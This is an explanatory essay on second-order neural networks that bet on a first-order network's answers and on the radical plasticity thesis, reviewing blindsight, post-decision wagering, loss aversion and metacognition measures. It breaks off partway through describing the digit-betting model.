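# Second-order networks that wager on first-order networks, and the radical plasticity thesis

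## Knowledge in a network and knowledge for a network

A second-order network is an artificial neural network that takes the states of another network as its input. In 2007 the psychologist Axel Cleeremans and his Brussels colleagues Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali began to train such networks to bet on whether the network beneath them had got its task right. They offered these small models as a sketch of how a brain could come to know that it knows something. The models accompany a larger claim, the radical plasticity thesis, which holds that a brain learns to be conscious by redescribing its own states to itself and by coming to care about some of those states more than others. Their 2007 paper, *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, describes consciousness as "the brain's theory about itself".

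Their argument starts with the criticism that an ordinary neural network can learn a great deal without any part of it having access to what it has learned. Judging this criticism requires some knowledge of how these networks learn.

### How a layered network learns

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, describes the most common network design. It has a layer of input units, a layer of hidden units and a layer of output units, and each unit is a crude model of a neuron. Each unit has an activity, which is a single number. Each connection between units has a weight, which is positive if the connection excites the receiving unit and negative if it inhibits it. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection and adds the products to get a total, x. Its own activity is then y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that maps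 any total to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits. Hinton's example has 256 input units, one for each small patch of the image, and ten output units, one for each digit. Between them sit nine hidden units. When the image is a 3, the output unit for 3 should be close to 1 and the other nine close to 0. The error measures how far the outputs are from that:

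E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is the actual activity of an output unit, d is its desired activity, and the sum runs over all the output units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines hidden units as those with no specified desired activity. Training must determine what they respond to.

Backpropagation is the procedure that does this. For every weight it works out how fast the error would change if the weight changed a little. It starts at the output units, where the discrepancy is simply y − d, and multiplies that by y(1 − y), the slope of the squeezing function. Multiplying again by the activity of the sending unit gives the figure for the weight between them. A hidden unit has no desired value to compare with, so its discrepancy is a sum over the output units it feeds: each one's slope-adjusted discrepancy times the connecting weight.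 The same steps then yield the figures for the weights one layer further back. Finally every weight moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w

The constant ε is the learning rate. If the error rises by 0.5 for each unit of increase in a weight, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that weight by 0.05. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. In the first simulation by Cleeremans and colleagues, an epoch consisted of ten digits, and training lasted 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1.

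Rumelhart and colleagues said that the procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Hinton thought the most serious objection was that it needs a teacher to supply the desired output, and people mostly lack one. He noted that a network that learns to reproduce its own input is an exception, because the input is also the desired output.

### Hinton's family trees

Cleeremans relies on an older demonstration by Hinton (1986). In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton invented two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, whose family trees have the same shape. Every fact about them consists of a person, a relationship and a second person. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", the network should activate the output units for Colin's two aunts.

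The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships. It did not encode nationality, so Colin's input was no more similar to his sister's than to any Italian's. The person units fed into a group of only six hidden units, which were followed by two more hidden layers and then the output. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 epochs and then inspected the weights into the six units.

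One of the six units had learned to separate the English from the Italians. Another coded a person's generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. Nationality was useful because English people in these trees have only English relatives, so it rules out half the possible answers. Once one unit codes nationality, the others don't need to. Colin and his Italian counterpart can then have nearly the same pattern of activity, so whatever the weights encode about one family carries over to the other. None of the six units coded sex. Hinton attributes this to the relationship terms, which already fix the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman) and so make the sex of the first person redundant.

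The trained network completed all four withheld facts correctly in one run, and three of the four in a second run that started from different random weights. Four items are too few for a strong test, but these were hard because the first person in each had never appeared with the right answer during training, and direct associations between names would have favored wrong answers.

### In the system, but not for it

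Cleeremans and colleagues accept all of this and ask what the network has gained by it. The network responds differently to Italians and to English people, so it is in some sense sensitive to nationality. But the nationality unit's activity can only contribute to an answer about somebody's relatives. Hinton, having looked at the weights, could have sorted the 24 names by nationality, but the network could not, and no part of it examines the nationality unit as he did.

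The point comes from *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), by the philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. In *Learning and Labeling* (1993), the philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes their central sentence, in which they describe what such a network has as "knowledge in the system, but it is not yet knowledge to the system". (Cleeremans writes "for" instead of "to", apparently with no change in meaning.) Dennett compares the network to a newly hatched cuckoo that pushes its rivals' eggs out of the nest. The cuckoo has no idea why it does this, although a biologist can give the reason.

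In *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, Cleeremans (2014) turns the complaint into an account of unconscious knowledge. A stored rule in a conventional computer program has no effect until a processor fetches it, whereas a neural network's long-term knowledge lies in its weights and takes effect whenever activity passes through them. For Cleeremans, unconscious knowledge is just knowledge that influences processing without being accessed, so plain networks are good models of it. Even if he is right about access, it takes a further argument to show that access is what separates conscious from unconscious states.

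According to Cleeremans and colleagues, the simplest way to give a network like Hinton's access to its own representations is to add a second network that takes the first network's hidden units as input and uses them, for example, to decide whether a pattern of activity is familiar. The first network's output units also take the hidden units as input, but the second network is outside the chain that leads from stimulus to answer, and its task is about the first network rather than about questions such as who Colin's aunts are. The network that does the original task is called the first-order network, and the added one is called the second-order network.

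### Representational redescription

Karmiloff-Smith used the term "representational redescription" for the change from knowledge in a system to knowledge for it, in which knowledge locked in one procedure is recoded into a form that other processes can use. She took the idea from watching children. *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) recounts one of her examples. A small French child says "un mouchoir", correctly, for "a handkerchief". Later the same child may say "un de mouchoir" to mean "one handkerchief", which is bad French but separates "one" from "a", as the ordinary phrase does not. Later still the child goes back to "un mouchoir". The behaviour is the same as at the start, but on Karmiloff-Smith's account the representation behind it is different, and the child can now reflect on it. She insisted that success drives the process, and that children redescribe what they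 can already do well. She and Clark therefore contrasted children with neural networks, which stop learning once they have mastered the task.

Karmiloff-Smith's best-known evidence is about drawing. She asked children who could already draw a house to draw one that does not exist. Those aged four to six left out the windows or changed their shape, while those aged eight to ten might add wings. She concluded that the younger children had a house-drawing routine that ran in a fixed order and could borrow nothing from other routines. Picard and Vinter (2007), in *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior*, report that other researchers found the same age difference when they used her instructions. But much younger children could draw a man with two heads when asked for one outright, and five-year-olds could stop midway through a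 drawing to insert something new. In Picard and Vinter's own four experiments, with 240 children aged five to nine, routines became less rigid as children got better at combining categories, as in a house with wings. The children became better able to interrupt the routine early, but not freer to vary the order of its steps. Flexibility does grow, then, but the early routine is easier to modify than Karmiloff-Smith first supposed.

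*Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (1993), by the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen, offers another explanation of the growth, one that needs no new representation. It imagines a child who has long had a concept of a leg and now acquires a process that matches this concept to the right part of the drawing routine, so the child can leave a leg out. This explanation is simpler, but Abrahamsen admits a difficulty. A general process should show its effects in many domains at once, and Karmiloff-Smith reported that children advance one domain at a time. Dennett accepts redescription but derives it from language. In his account, a toddler who mutters "Hot!" near the stove, half understanding it, is acquiring labels, which a mind can examine. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith instead treat language as one product of a capacity to redescribe. If Dennett is right, a second network without a language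 lacks the main thing it needs for redescription.

Redescription as Karmiloff-Smith conceived it also differs from anything a modeller wires up, because she thought of it as something learners do unprompted. McClelland describes work by Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activity specifies the weights of a target network, and a further network transforms that pattern so that a strategy for winning a game becomes a strategy for losing it. The pattern is knowledge in a form another process can use, but Lampinen arranged the transformation. Similarly, Cleeremans and colleagues chose what their second-order networks would take as input and what they would learn to do with it. The Brussels group conceded this point in 2007, when they required a conscious system to have learned about its representations by itself and said that no artificial system of the day had done so.

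### Higher-order thoughts and blindsight

The further argument, from access to consciousness, comes from higher-order thought theory, which the philosopher David Rosenthal developed. On this theory, a mental state such as seeing red is conscious when the person has a thought that she is in that state. If she sees red but doesn't represent herself as seeing it, the seeing is unconscious. Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought is ordinarily unconscious too. If it had to be conscious, it would need another conscious thought about it, and so on without end. It becomes conscious only when the person has a still higher thought about it, as happens in introspection. A second-order network could therefore have a role in such a theory without being conscious, and *Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012) accordingly treats redescription as something the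 brain does automatically and unconsciously. However, higher-order theorists set stricter conditions on what counts as the right kind of thought, and a small network may well fail to meet them.

Blindsight is the standard example of sensitivity without awareness. Damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, can leave a person with a region of the visual field in which she reports seeing nothing. If an experimenter presses her to guess whether or where a light appeared there, she may be right far more often than chance. Some patients mention a vague feeling that something happened, though they would not call it seeing. Blindsight patients have the information but say they are only guessing. Experimenters have asked one such patient, GY, to bet on his guesses.

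### Scoring the bets

That method is post-decision wagering, in which a person makes a decision and then bets high or low that it was correct. A wager is advantageous if it is high on a correct decision or low on an error. Scoring people by how many advantageous wagers they make combines two things that signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions under noise, separates.

Type 1 sensitivity is how well a person tells stimuli apart. In a detection task, let H be the proportion of trials with a stimulus on which they answer "yes", and F the proportion of trials without a stimulus on which they answer "yes". Their sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z(p) is the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the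 mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

Type 2 sensitivity applies the same arithmetic to the bets. It is how well the bets tell a person's correct decisions from her errors. Let H2 be the share of her correct decisions on which she bets high, and F2 the share of her errors on which she bets high. Then:

type 2 d′ = z(H2) − z(F2)

c = −(z(H2) + z(F2))/2

The second quantity, c, is the type 2 criterion, which measures how readily she bets high, regardless of how well she can tell correct decisions from errors. A positive c means she is reluctant to bet high, and a negative c means she is inclined to.

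Anna, an invented bettor, makes 200 decisions and gets 150 right. She bets high on 120 of the correct ones and on 15 of the 50 errors, so H2 is 0.80 and F2 is 0.30. Since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.30) = −0.52, her type 2 d′ is about 1.37 and her criterion about −0.16. Ben also gets 150 right but hates to lose money.

| | High bets on 150 correct decisions | High bets on 50 errors | Type 2 d′ | Criterion c | Advantageous wagers |
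|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 120 | 15 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 155 of 200 |
| Ben | 66 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.85 | 113 of 200 |

Counting advantageous wagers suggests that Ben barely knows when he is right, but type 2 d′ suggests that he knows it as well as Anna does and differs only in his caution. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy are distorted in similar ways. Type 2 d′ also has a weakness, because someone who sees the stimuli better has more information when she bets. Researchers now often correct for this with meta-d′, which *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention* uses and explains as the type 1 sensitivity that would produce the observed confidence ratings in an ideal judge.

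Timmermans and colleagues have a more basic reservation about applying the arithmetic of type 1 tasks to bets. In a type 1 task, "no" means that there was no stimulus. A low bet means that the person is unsure of her decision, not that it was wrong, and some of her unsure decisions will be correct by luck. Someone who bet low on all her errors and on nothing else would not have been guessing, because with two answers to choose from, she would have known the right one every time.

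## What human wagers show about awareness

Cleeremans and his colleagues set out to reproduce the bets reported by Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (2007). In each of the paper's three experiments, people did well at a task but bet as if they didn't know they were doing well. Persaud and his co-authors concluded that the knowledge behind the good performance was unconscious.

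### GY's bets

GY has blindsight because a car accident damaged the visual areas of his brain. *Betting on Consciousness*, by Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff, describes a test in which he had to say whether a faint patch of stripes was present on a screen. He was right on 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, but he bet high on only 48% of his correct answers.

In another test he had to say where a stimulus was. Some stimuli were in his blind field and too weak for him to be aware of them (subthreshold). Others were strong enough for him to be aware of them (suprathreshold), and some of these were in the blind field too. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, reproduce the results as percentages of the trials in each condition:

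| Stimuli | Bet | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subthreshold | High | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| | Low | 62 | 20 | 82 |
| | Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Suprathreshold | High | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| | Low | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| | Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

When GY was aware of the stimuli, he bet high on 80% of his correct decisions (72 out of 90) and on 20% of his errors. When he was unaware of them, he bet high on 16% of his correct decisions and 23% of his errors, which puts his type 2 d′ slightly below zero. The share of advantageous wagers fell from 80% to 32%.

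Caution explains part of that fall, since GY made few high bets of any kind on the weak stimuli. But Ben, the invented bettor who hated to lose money, was also cautious, and he was nearly always right when he bet high. GY was right less often on his high bets (67%) than on his low ones (76%).

The comparison is flawed because GY was also more accurate with the strong stimuli, which by itself tends to raise type 2 d′. Persaud and others therefore tested him again in 2011, matching his accuracy in the blind and sighted fields. The philosopher Matthias Michel reports in *Confidence in consciousness research* that GY's bets still tracked his accuracy less well in the blind field.

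### Letter strings and decks of cards

The second experiment tested healthy volunteers on artificial grammar learning. They memorised strings of letters such as TSXVPP without knowing that rules had generated them. The experimenters then told the volunteers that there were rules, without saying what they were, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the rules. After each judgement the volunteers bet £1 or £2. They judged about 81% of the strings correctly, and bet £2 on 45% of their correct judgements and 33% of their errors.

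Next the experimenters explained the rules and, to keep accuracy from rising, showed the strings more briefly. Volunteers now judged 73% correctly, and bet high on about 73% of their correct judgements and about 27% of their errors. (Pasquali and colleagues read the betting figures off a graph.) Knowing the rules improved the betting a great deal even though accuracy was no higher.

Dienes and Seth (2009) point out in *Gambling on the unconscious* that the volunteers were somewhat more accurate on high bets than on low ones even before they learned the rules, which indicates some conscious knowledge. They were also right on 77% of their low bets, which looks like unconscious knowledge if a low bet means the volunteer had no idea. The experiment therefore suggests that the volunteers had both kinds of knowledge.

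The third experiment added bets to the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. In the long run, players lose money on some decks, which offer large wins but even larger penalties, and make money on the others, which offer small wins. Before turning over each card, players bet on whether it would win. According to Dobbs and colleagues, players usually drew at least 30 cards from the good decks before betting aggressively on them.

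In a second version, the experimenters stopped every ten trials to ask players about the decks, such as how much they would expect to win on average from ten cards from deck 1. The questions did not change which decks players chose, but the delay before they bet well disappeared. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) uses this result to explain an older disagreement. Antoine Bechara and colleagues had asked players open-ended questions and found that they chose well before they could say why. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked for numbers and found that players knew what they were doing. Persaud argues that the more precise questions had made these players aware of what they were doing.

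Pasquali and colleagues think bets are a poor measure of awareness in this task. Each card shows the player immediately whether her bet won, so she could learn to bet well gradually, as she learns to choose decks, without being aware of either. Early low bets are also ambiguous. A card from a good deck can still lose, so a player with a fair idea of which decks are good may reasonably wait before raising her stake.

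### Why bets seemed objective

Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, divide measures of awareness into objective ones, which rely on performance, and subjective ones, which rely on reports. An objective measure would count GY as aware because he performs above chance. This assumes that performance and awareness go together, and blindsight is supposed to be the counterexample. A subjective measure avoids that assumption but depends on how much experience a person requires before saying she saw something.

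Persaud wanted to keep the person's own assessment but avoid two weaknesses of asking for it. First, people have little reason to report a faint hunch and may be embarrassed to, but the chance to win money gives them a reason to reveal it. Second, answers depend on the wording of the question. For example, in 1911 Édouard Claparède described an amnesic patient whom he had pricked with a pin hidden in his hand. She later withdrew her hand whenever she saw him, but denied remembering the pinprick. When he kept asking why, she said that you never know who might have a pin in his hand. Bettors don't have to interpret words like "aware" or "confident", so even young children can bet. Ted Ruffman and colleagues had three-year-olds predict where a character in a story would go and bet counters on their answers. The children tended to bet high on wrong predictions, even while looking at the right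 place.

These are real advantages, but they don't make wagering an objective measure in Jimenez and colleagues' sense. A bet still reflects the bettor's own opinion of how likely she is to be right, and Pasquali and colleagues class it with the subjective measures. Persaud's inference also assumes that people bet high whenever they think they know the answer, and that people who consciously see something can tell when they are right about it.

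### Losing hurts more than winning pleases

Dienes and Seth explain why a low bet could be taken to mean complete ignorance. Suppose a person thinks she has a probability p of being right, and bets an amount V. On average she gains

pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V

If p is even slightly above one half, her expected gain is positive and grows with V, so she should always make the larger bet. If p is exactly one half, the size of the bet makes no difference. On this reasoning, a low bet implies that she thinks she knows nothing.

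The reasoning only works if she cares equally about gains and losses. Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi, in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, describe wagering as an attempt to align the subject's objectives with the experimenter's by means of money, and how well it does so depends on how the subject values money. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher argued in 2008 that most people are loss averse, meaning that losing a sum bothers them more than winning the same sum pleases them. Suppose losses count λ times as much as gains. The larger bet is then worthwhile only if

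p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the threshold is one half, as before. With λ = 2 it is two thirds, so someone who is 60% sure of her answer will bet low.

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated λ for each of 13 people and found values from 1.94 to 4.53, averaging 2.74. In the simple formula, the average gives a threshold of 73%. GY was right on 70% of trials when detecting stripes and 74% when locating weak stimuli, so he could have known these odds exactly and still have had a sensible reason to bet low. Nobody knows GY's own λ, but the effect of loss aversion is large enough that we can't infer a lack of awareness directly from his low bets.

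Fleming and Dolan also tested the effect of the stakes. Their participants saw a heavily masked string of four letters and decided whether it was a word. The low bet was always 50p, and the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block. The simple formula predicts that the size of the high bet won't matter, since it compares gains with losses of the same size. Fleming and Dolan's model allows losses to grow faster than gains as the stakes rise, so it predicts fewer high bets when more money is at risk. As the model predicts, people used the high bet less often after correct decisions as it grew, although they distinguished words from non-words equally well at every stake.

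Most of the change was in the type 2 criterion. For the strings that were hardest to see, type 2 d′ also fell, from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets. Calculating type 2 sensitivity may therefore not avoid the problem, because higher stakes can apparently make people worse at telling their correct decisions from their errors even when they see just as well.

The relevant measure of GY's wagering is his type 2 sensitivity, or how well his bets distinguish his correct answers from his errors. Persaud and his co-authors argued instead from the percentage of correct answers on which he bet high, which at 48% was no better than chance. But 50% isn't a meaningful baseline, because someone who knew nothing might always bet high or never do so, and changing the stakes raises or lowers the percentage.

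### Could caution explain everything?

Colin Clifford and colleagues argued that GY's bets can be explained without any missing information. As Persaud recounts, they built a signal detection model that used the same sensory evidence for the visual decision and the bet, and it could mimic his behaviour. In models of this kind, the evidence on each trial is a single number. The system gives one answer if the number is above a cut-off and the other if it is below, and it bets high only if the number is far enough from the cut-off. If the required distance is large, most correct answers will receive low bets.

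Loss aversion explains rather well why GY would have used the information profitably for his visual decisions but not for his bets, though Persaud argues that this is difficult to explain unless he lacked awareness. A wrong high bet costs more than a wrong low one, while a wrong answer about the stimulus costs the same whichever answer he gives.

GY's results with weak stimuli in the location test are a better reply. A cautious bettor saves her high bets for the trials with the strongest evidence. In the simplest model, with two possible answers and normally distributed evidence, such a bettor who matched GY by being right on 74% of trials and betting high on 18% of all trials should be right on about 93% of her high bets. GY was right on only 67%. Anxiety about money might have made his betting less discriminating, as it seems to have done for the faintest words in Fleming and Dolan's experiment,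 but there it only halved type 2 d′, and GY's betting showed none.

Dienes and Seth examined caution in the grammar task by having 40 students bet one or two sweets on each judgement, while another 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Both groups judged about two thirds of the strings correctly. The bettors bet only one sweet on 63% of trials, whereas the other group said they were guessing on 46%. The bets were no better than the verbal reports at separating correct judgements from errors.

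To measure risk aversion, Dienes and Seth also asked most of the students what they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of winning £10, and of winning £100. Among those who bet, the more risk averse had lower type 2 d′ (a correlation of 0.52 between willingness to take risks and type 2 d′). Those who answered in words showed no significant relationship. Risk aversion therefore biased the wagers but not the verbal reports, although Persaud had recommended wagering as a way to avoid the biases of verbal reports.

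Schurger and Sher had suggested letting people choose between being paid for a correct decision and being paid according to chance. Dienes and Seth tried a version of this with 30 more students. After judging a string, each student shuffled two cards, one of which was worth a sweet, and picked one. The student then chose whether the judgement or the card would determine if they won a sweet. Students could not lose sweets, and those with no preference were to choose the card.

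The students chose the card on only 28% of trials, and risk aversion no longer made a detectable difference. When they did choose it, 58% of their judgements about the strings were still correct, significantly above chance. So people can have some knowledge that they rate as no better than chance. The 58% is well below the 77% that Persaud's volunteers scored on their low bets, although the two studies used different strings.

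The same question arises in the Iowa task. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* reports an experiment that measured each player's risk aversion separately and used it to predict their bets. Risk aversion explained only part of the delay. The separate measure was also unrelated to the risk aversion that players showed during the card game, so a separate questionnaire may not be enough to correct for it.

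Some experimenters have tried to talk people out of their caution. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, they told people that it was fine to bet high all the time and that they should "go for it" on even a vague hunch. This might produce more high bets, but it makes the results depend on wording again, which Persaud had hoped to avoid.

### Knowing that one is right and having an experience

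The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008) that even if a person's bets show exactly how well she can tell when she is right, they do not directly measure her awareness. Metacognitive content is what a person represents about her own mental states, such as that her last answer was probably correct. Sensory consciousness is the experience of the stimulus. Seth thinks that no behaviour can measure experience directly, and that wagers need a theory to connect them with it.

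Good betting and consciousness may not be tightly linked. Betting well might not require consciousness, since Fleming and Dolan cite an experiment in which people learned to make profitable choices in response to stimuli they could not consciously detect. Dienes and Seth add that simple machine learning programs can learn to bet advantageously, citing the 2007 work of Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali. The networks meant to explain what wagers measure are therefore also evidence that a system can wager well without being conscious. Conversely, a person might have an experience that her judgements about her own performance do not draw on. The philosopher Ned Block has argued that the contents of consciousness may "overflow" what a person can access in this way.

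Michel defends the use of confidence and wagers, but he does not claim that a single bet reveals whether a single stimulus was conscious. If experimenters paid him $100 every time he answered "guess", he would always give that answer, and his visual experience would stay the same. His proposal concerns metacognitive efficiency, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence reflects all the evidence behind her decisions, and a lower ratio means that some of that evidence is lost. Michel's central assumption is that unconscious perception is one cause of this loss. If so, efficiency should be lower when people perceive something unconsciously than when they perceive it consciously.

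Michel's best evidence comes from an experiment by Vlassova and colleagues (2014), in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The experimenters also showed other dots to one eye, masked so well that people could not tell whether they were moving together. When the hidden dots drifted in the same direction as the visible ones, judgements became more accurate, but confidence and meta-d′ stayed the same. Michel's assumption predicts this result, though the result doesn't show that all unconscious information improves decisions without changing confidence, or that conscious information never does.

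An experiment by Charles and colleagues (2013) is harder for Michel to explain. People saw masked digits and decided whether each was higher or lower than five. Even for digits they reported not seeing, their confidence ratings distinguished correct decisions from errors well above chance. Michel replies that the lowest option on the confidence scale was "error", not "guess", and that people who had answered in a hurry could have changed their minds afterwards. The effect was indeed much smaller without time pressure. He adds that people may have been cautious about saying "seen", in which case some "unseen" digits were faintly visible.

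Michel accepts that memory lapses, random noise and other faults can also reduce efficiency, so a low ratio by itself proves little. He recommends comparing conditions that differ only in awareness, which is why he values the 2011 test of GY with matched accuracy. He argues that Block's overflow would undermine ordinary reports as much as confidence ratings, and that doctors and opticians successfully rely on ordinary reports every day. This shifts the burden of proof onto the sceptic, but it doesn't establish that someone who can't judge her own accuracy lacks conscious experience.

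He also denies that his method presupposes a higher-order theory of consciousness. Rosenthal, whose theory the Brussels networks draw on, rejects confidence ratings as a measure of consciousness. Being sure of an answer is not the same as representing oneself as seeing the stimulus. Blindsight patients who have a vague, non-visual feeling that something happened, for example, might bet well while seeing nothing.

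### Is blindsight unconscious?

Some researchers doubt that patients like GY lack visual experience. They think that blindsight may be weak and abnormal conscious vision, and that patients deny seeing because the experience is so unlike ordinary sight.

The answers experimenters offer can affect whether a patient appears to be aware of a stimulus. If the only choices are "seen" and "not seen", a patient with a very faint impression has to pick one. The Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard introduced in 2004, has four choices: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and an absolutely clear image. A patient might glimpse the stimulus on 40 of 100 trials and be right on 36 of them, then experience nothing on the other 60 and be right on 30 by luck. If she said "not seen" every time, she would appear to have 66% accuracy with no awareness. The four-point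 scale would show that all her success beyond chance came from the glimpses.

In a 2008 study of one patient, *Seeing without seeing? Degraded conscious vision in a blindsight patient*, Overgaard, Cleeremans and several colleagues suggested that blindsight might involve some conscious vision. At about the same time, Cleeremans was modelling blindsight as a failure of metarepresentation. The two ideas are compatible if awareness comes in degrees, but experiments on that question have produced conflicting results. Jimenez and colleagues list some studies in which visual awareness appears all at once and others in which it passes through intermediate stages.

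Michel objects to the four-point scale because somebody may have a glimpse of something without consciously seeing the feature that the task is about. In experiments with masked stimuli, people sometimes see the colour of a pattern but not its orientation. They can truthfully report a glimpse, but even if they then get the orientation right, their report isn't evidence that they consciously saw the orientation. A blindsight patient who reports a glimpse might similarly be aware that something happened but not of which way it moved.

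The philosopher Ian Phillips, whom Michel cites as a sceptic about unconscious perception, has argued that blindsight in general is degraded conscious vision combined with a cautious criterion for reporting it. Michel cites his 2021 reply to Phillips, written with the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, and two earlier papers on blindsight for the claim that researchers can establish the absence of awareness without using confidence or bets. If that is right, researchers don't need GY's poor betting to show that he is unaware, and they can instead use it to test whether betting tracks awareness.

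Michel also argues that caution cannot explain GY's bets, because GY was willing to bet high on stimuli in his blind field but lacked metacognitive sensitivity. GY showed this willingness more clearly in the stripe detection test, where he bet high on about half of his correct answers, than in the location test, where he bet high on only 18% of weak stimuli. But the point about sensitivity holds, because caution would have made his high bets rarer and more accurate, and they were not more accurate.

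Phillips can still defend his position if he stops using caution to explain the bets. Suppose that GY's experiences in his blind field are faint and unfamiliar. He might then misjudge when they are reliable, just as a person with new hearing aids might misjudge which sounds to trust. His bets would be poor even though he was conscious of the stimuli. Matching his accuracy in the two fields does not rule this out, because he has had a lifetime of practice at judging ordinary sight and much less at judging whatever remains in the blind field. Poor betting is evidence against conscious vision only if we assume that people can normally tell how far to trust their conscious experiences, including very odd ones.

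Studies of healthy viewers give little support to the idea of unconscious perception. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau asked people to make two visual decisions and then choose the one they were more confident about, so that a general reluctance to express confidence could not affect the result. They found that people's insight into their own perception was optimal even for masked stimuli. Masking healthy people's vision evidently doesn't reproduce what Persaud found in GY, and GY is only one patient. In *Metacognition for orientation discrimination*, Cavanaugh, Goris and colleagues (2025) have since tested stroke patients, both at places in the blind field where training had restored their ability to judge orientation and at places where it was still impaired. Comparing the two can show whether patients who relearn a visual skill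 also learn when to trust it.

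## Networks that read another network's hidden units

In 2007 Cleeremans and colleagues wanted to find out whether one network could learn anything useful from another network's hidden units. They had not yet tried to reproduce bets made by GY or anyone else. They built two models around a first-order network that recognises digits. A second-order network learns to copy the first-order network's state in one model, and to bet on the first-order network's answers in the other. Both second-order networks are hidden-unit readers, meaning that their only input is the activity of the first-order network's hidden units.

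### Copying a network's state

The first-order network in the copying model has 20 input units that represent the shape of a digit, five hidden units and ten output units. Each time this network processes a digit, the program copies the activities of the five hidden units onto the five input units of the second-order network. The second-order network has either five or ten hidden units and 35 output units, on which it has to reproduce the activity of every unit in the first-order network (20 + 5 + 10).

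Cleeremans and colleagues trained five pairs of networks for each size of second-order hidden layer. They used a momentum of 0.9, so each change to a weight also included 0.9 times the previous change. To compare networks with different numbers of outputs, they expressed each network's error as a proportion of its error before training.

The first-order network improved faster at the start. After 50 to 100 epochs the second-order network was ahead, while the first-order network's error proportion was still at least 0.40. Its lead then shrank, and the first-order network eventually overtook the second-order networks that had only five hidden units.

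Cleeremans and colleagues infer that the first-order network's hidden units became stable enough for another network to learn from before the first-order network could do its own task well. The second-order network could then extract information about the first-order network's overall state, which the first-order network could not do itself. If awareness works the same way, some of what a person has learned would become available to higher-order representations while she is still learning. This fits their general view that a representation must be strong, stable and distinctive before another representation can be about it.

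The second-order network's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two networks have different tasks. Five of the second-order network's 35 targets are its own inputs. Ten more are the first-order network's outputs, which are calculated from the same five hidden units through a single layer of weights. The remaining 20 are the image of the digit. There are only ten images, so the second-order network only has to tell ten patterns of hidden activity apart.

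Some of the error also disappears without any knowledge of individual digits. Suppose that small starting weights leave every output of the first-order network near 0.5. Every target is 0 or 1, so the root-mean-square error is 0.5. If the network learns only that each digit comes up one time in ten, and sets every output to 0.1, the error falls to

√(0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.3

The first-order network's error proportion is now 0.6, although it can't tell a 3 from a 7. On this assumption, an error proportion of 0.40 reflects some knowledge of digits. But the second-order network's error has a different baseline, which depends on the shapes of the digits and on what the first-order network is doing at the time. A lower error proportion for one network therefore doesn't mean it has learned more than the other.

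It is also unclear whether the information that became available was learned knowledge. Even with random weights, a first-order network will normally produce a different pattern of hidden activity for each digit. If an experimenter froze those weights, the patterns would be stable, and a second-order network could learn to reconstruct the images from them even though the first-order network had learned nothing. Training a second-order network on a frozen, untrained first-order network would separate the effect of stability from the effect of knowledge, but Cleeremans and colleagues do not report this control.

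Copying also involves no evaluation. If the first-order network calls a 3 an 8, the second-order network earns full marks for reproducing the mistake.

### Betting on digits

In the betting model, the second-order network evaluates the first-order network's answers by betting on them. The first-order network has seven input units, one for each bar of a digital watch display, so an 8 activates all seven and a 1 activates only two. It has 100 hidden units and ten output units. Its hidden units also feed a separate pool of 100 hidden units in the second-order network, which has one output unit for a high bet and one for a low bet. The more active of these two output units determines the bet.

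The second-order network learns to bet high when the first-order network has named the digit correctly and low when it has not. Both networks learn at the same time, which makes betting harder. The hidden pattern for a 3 changes as the first-order network learns, and the right bet changes from low to high once the first-order network can recognise a 3.

The first-order network had a learning rate of 0.15 and a momentum of 0.5. Cleeremans and colleagues gave the second-order network a learning rate of 0.1 in a "high awareness" condition and 10⁻⁷ in a "low awareness" condition. They trained ten networks for 200 epochs and averaged the results.

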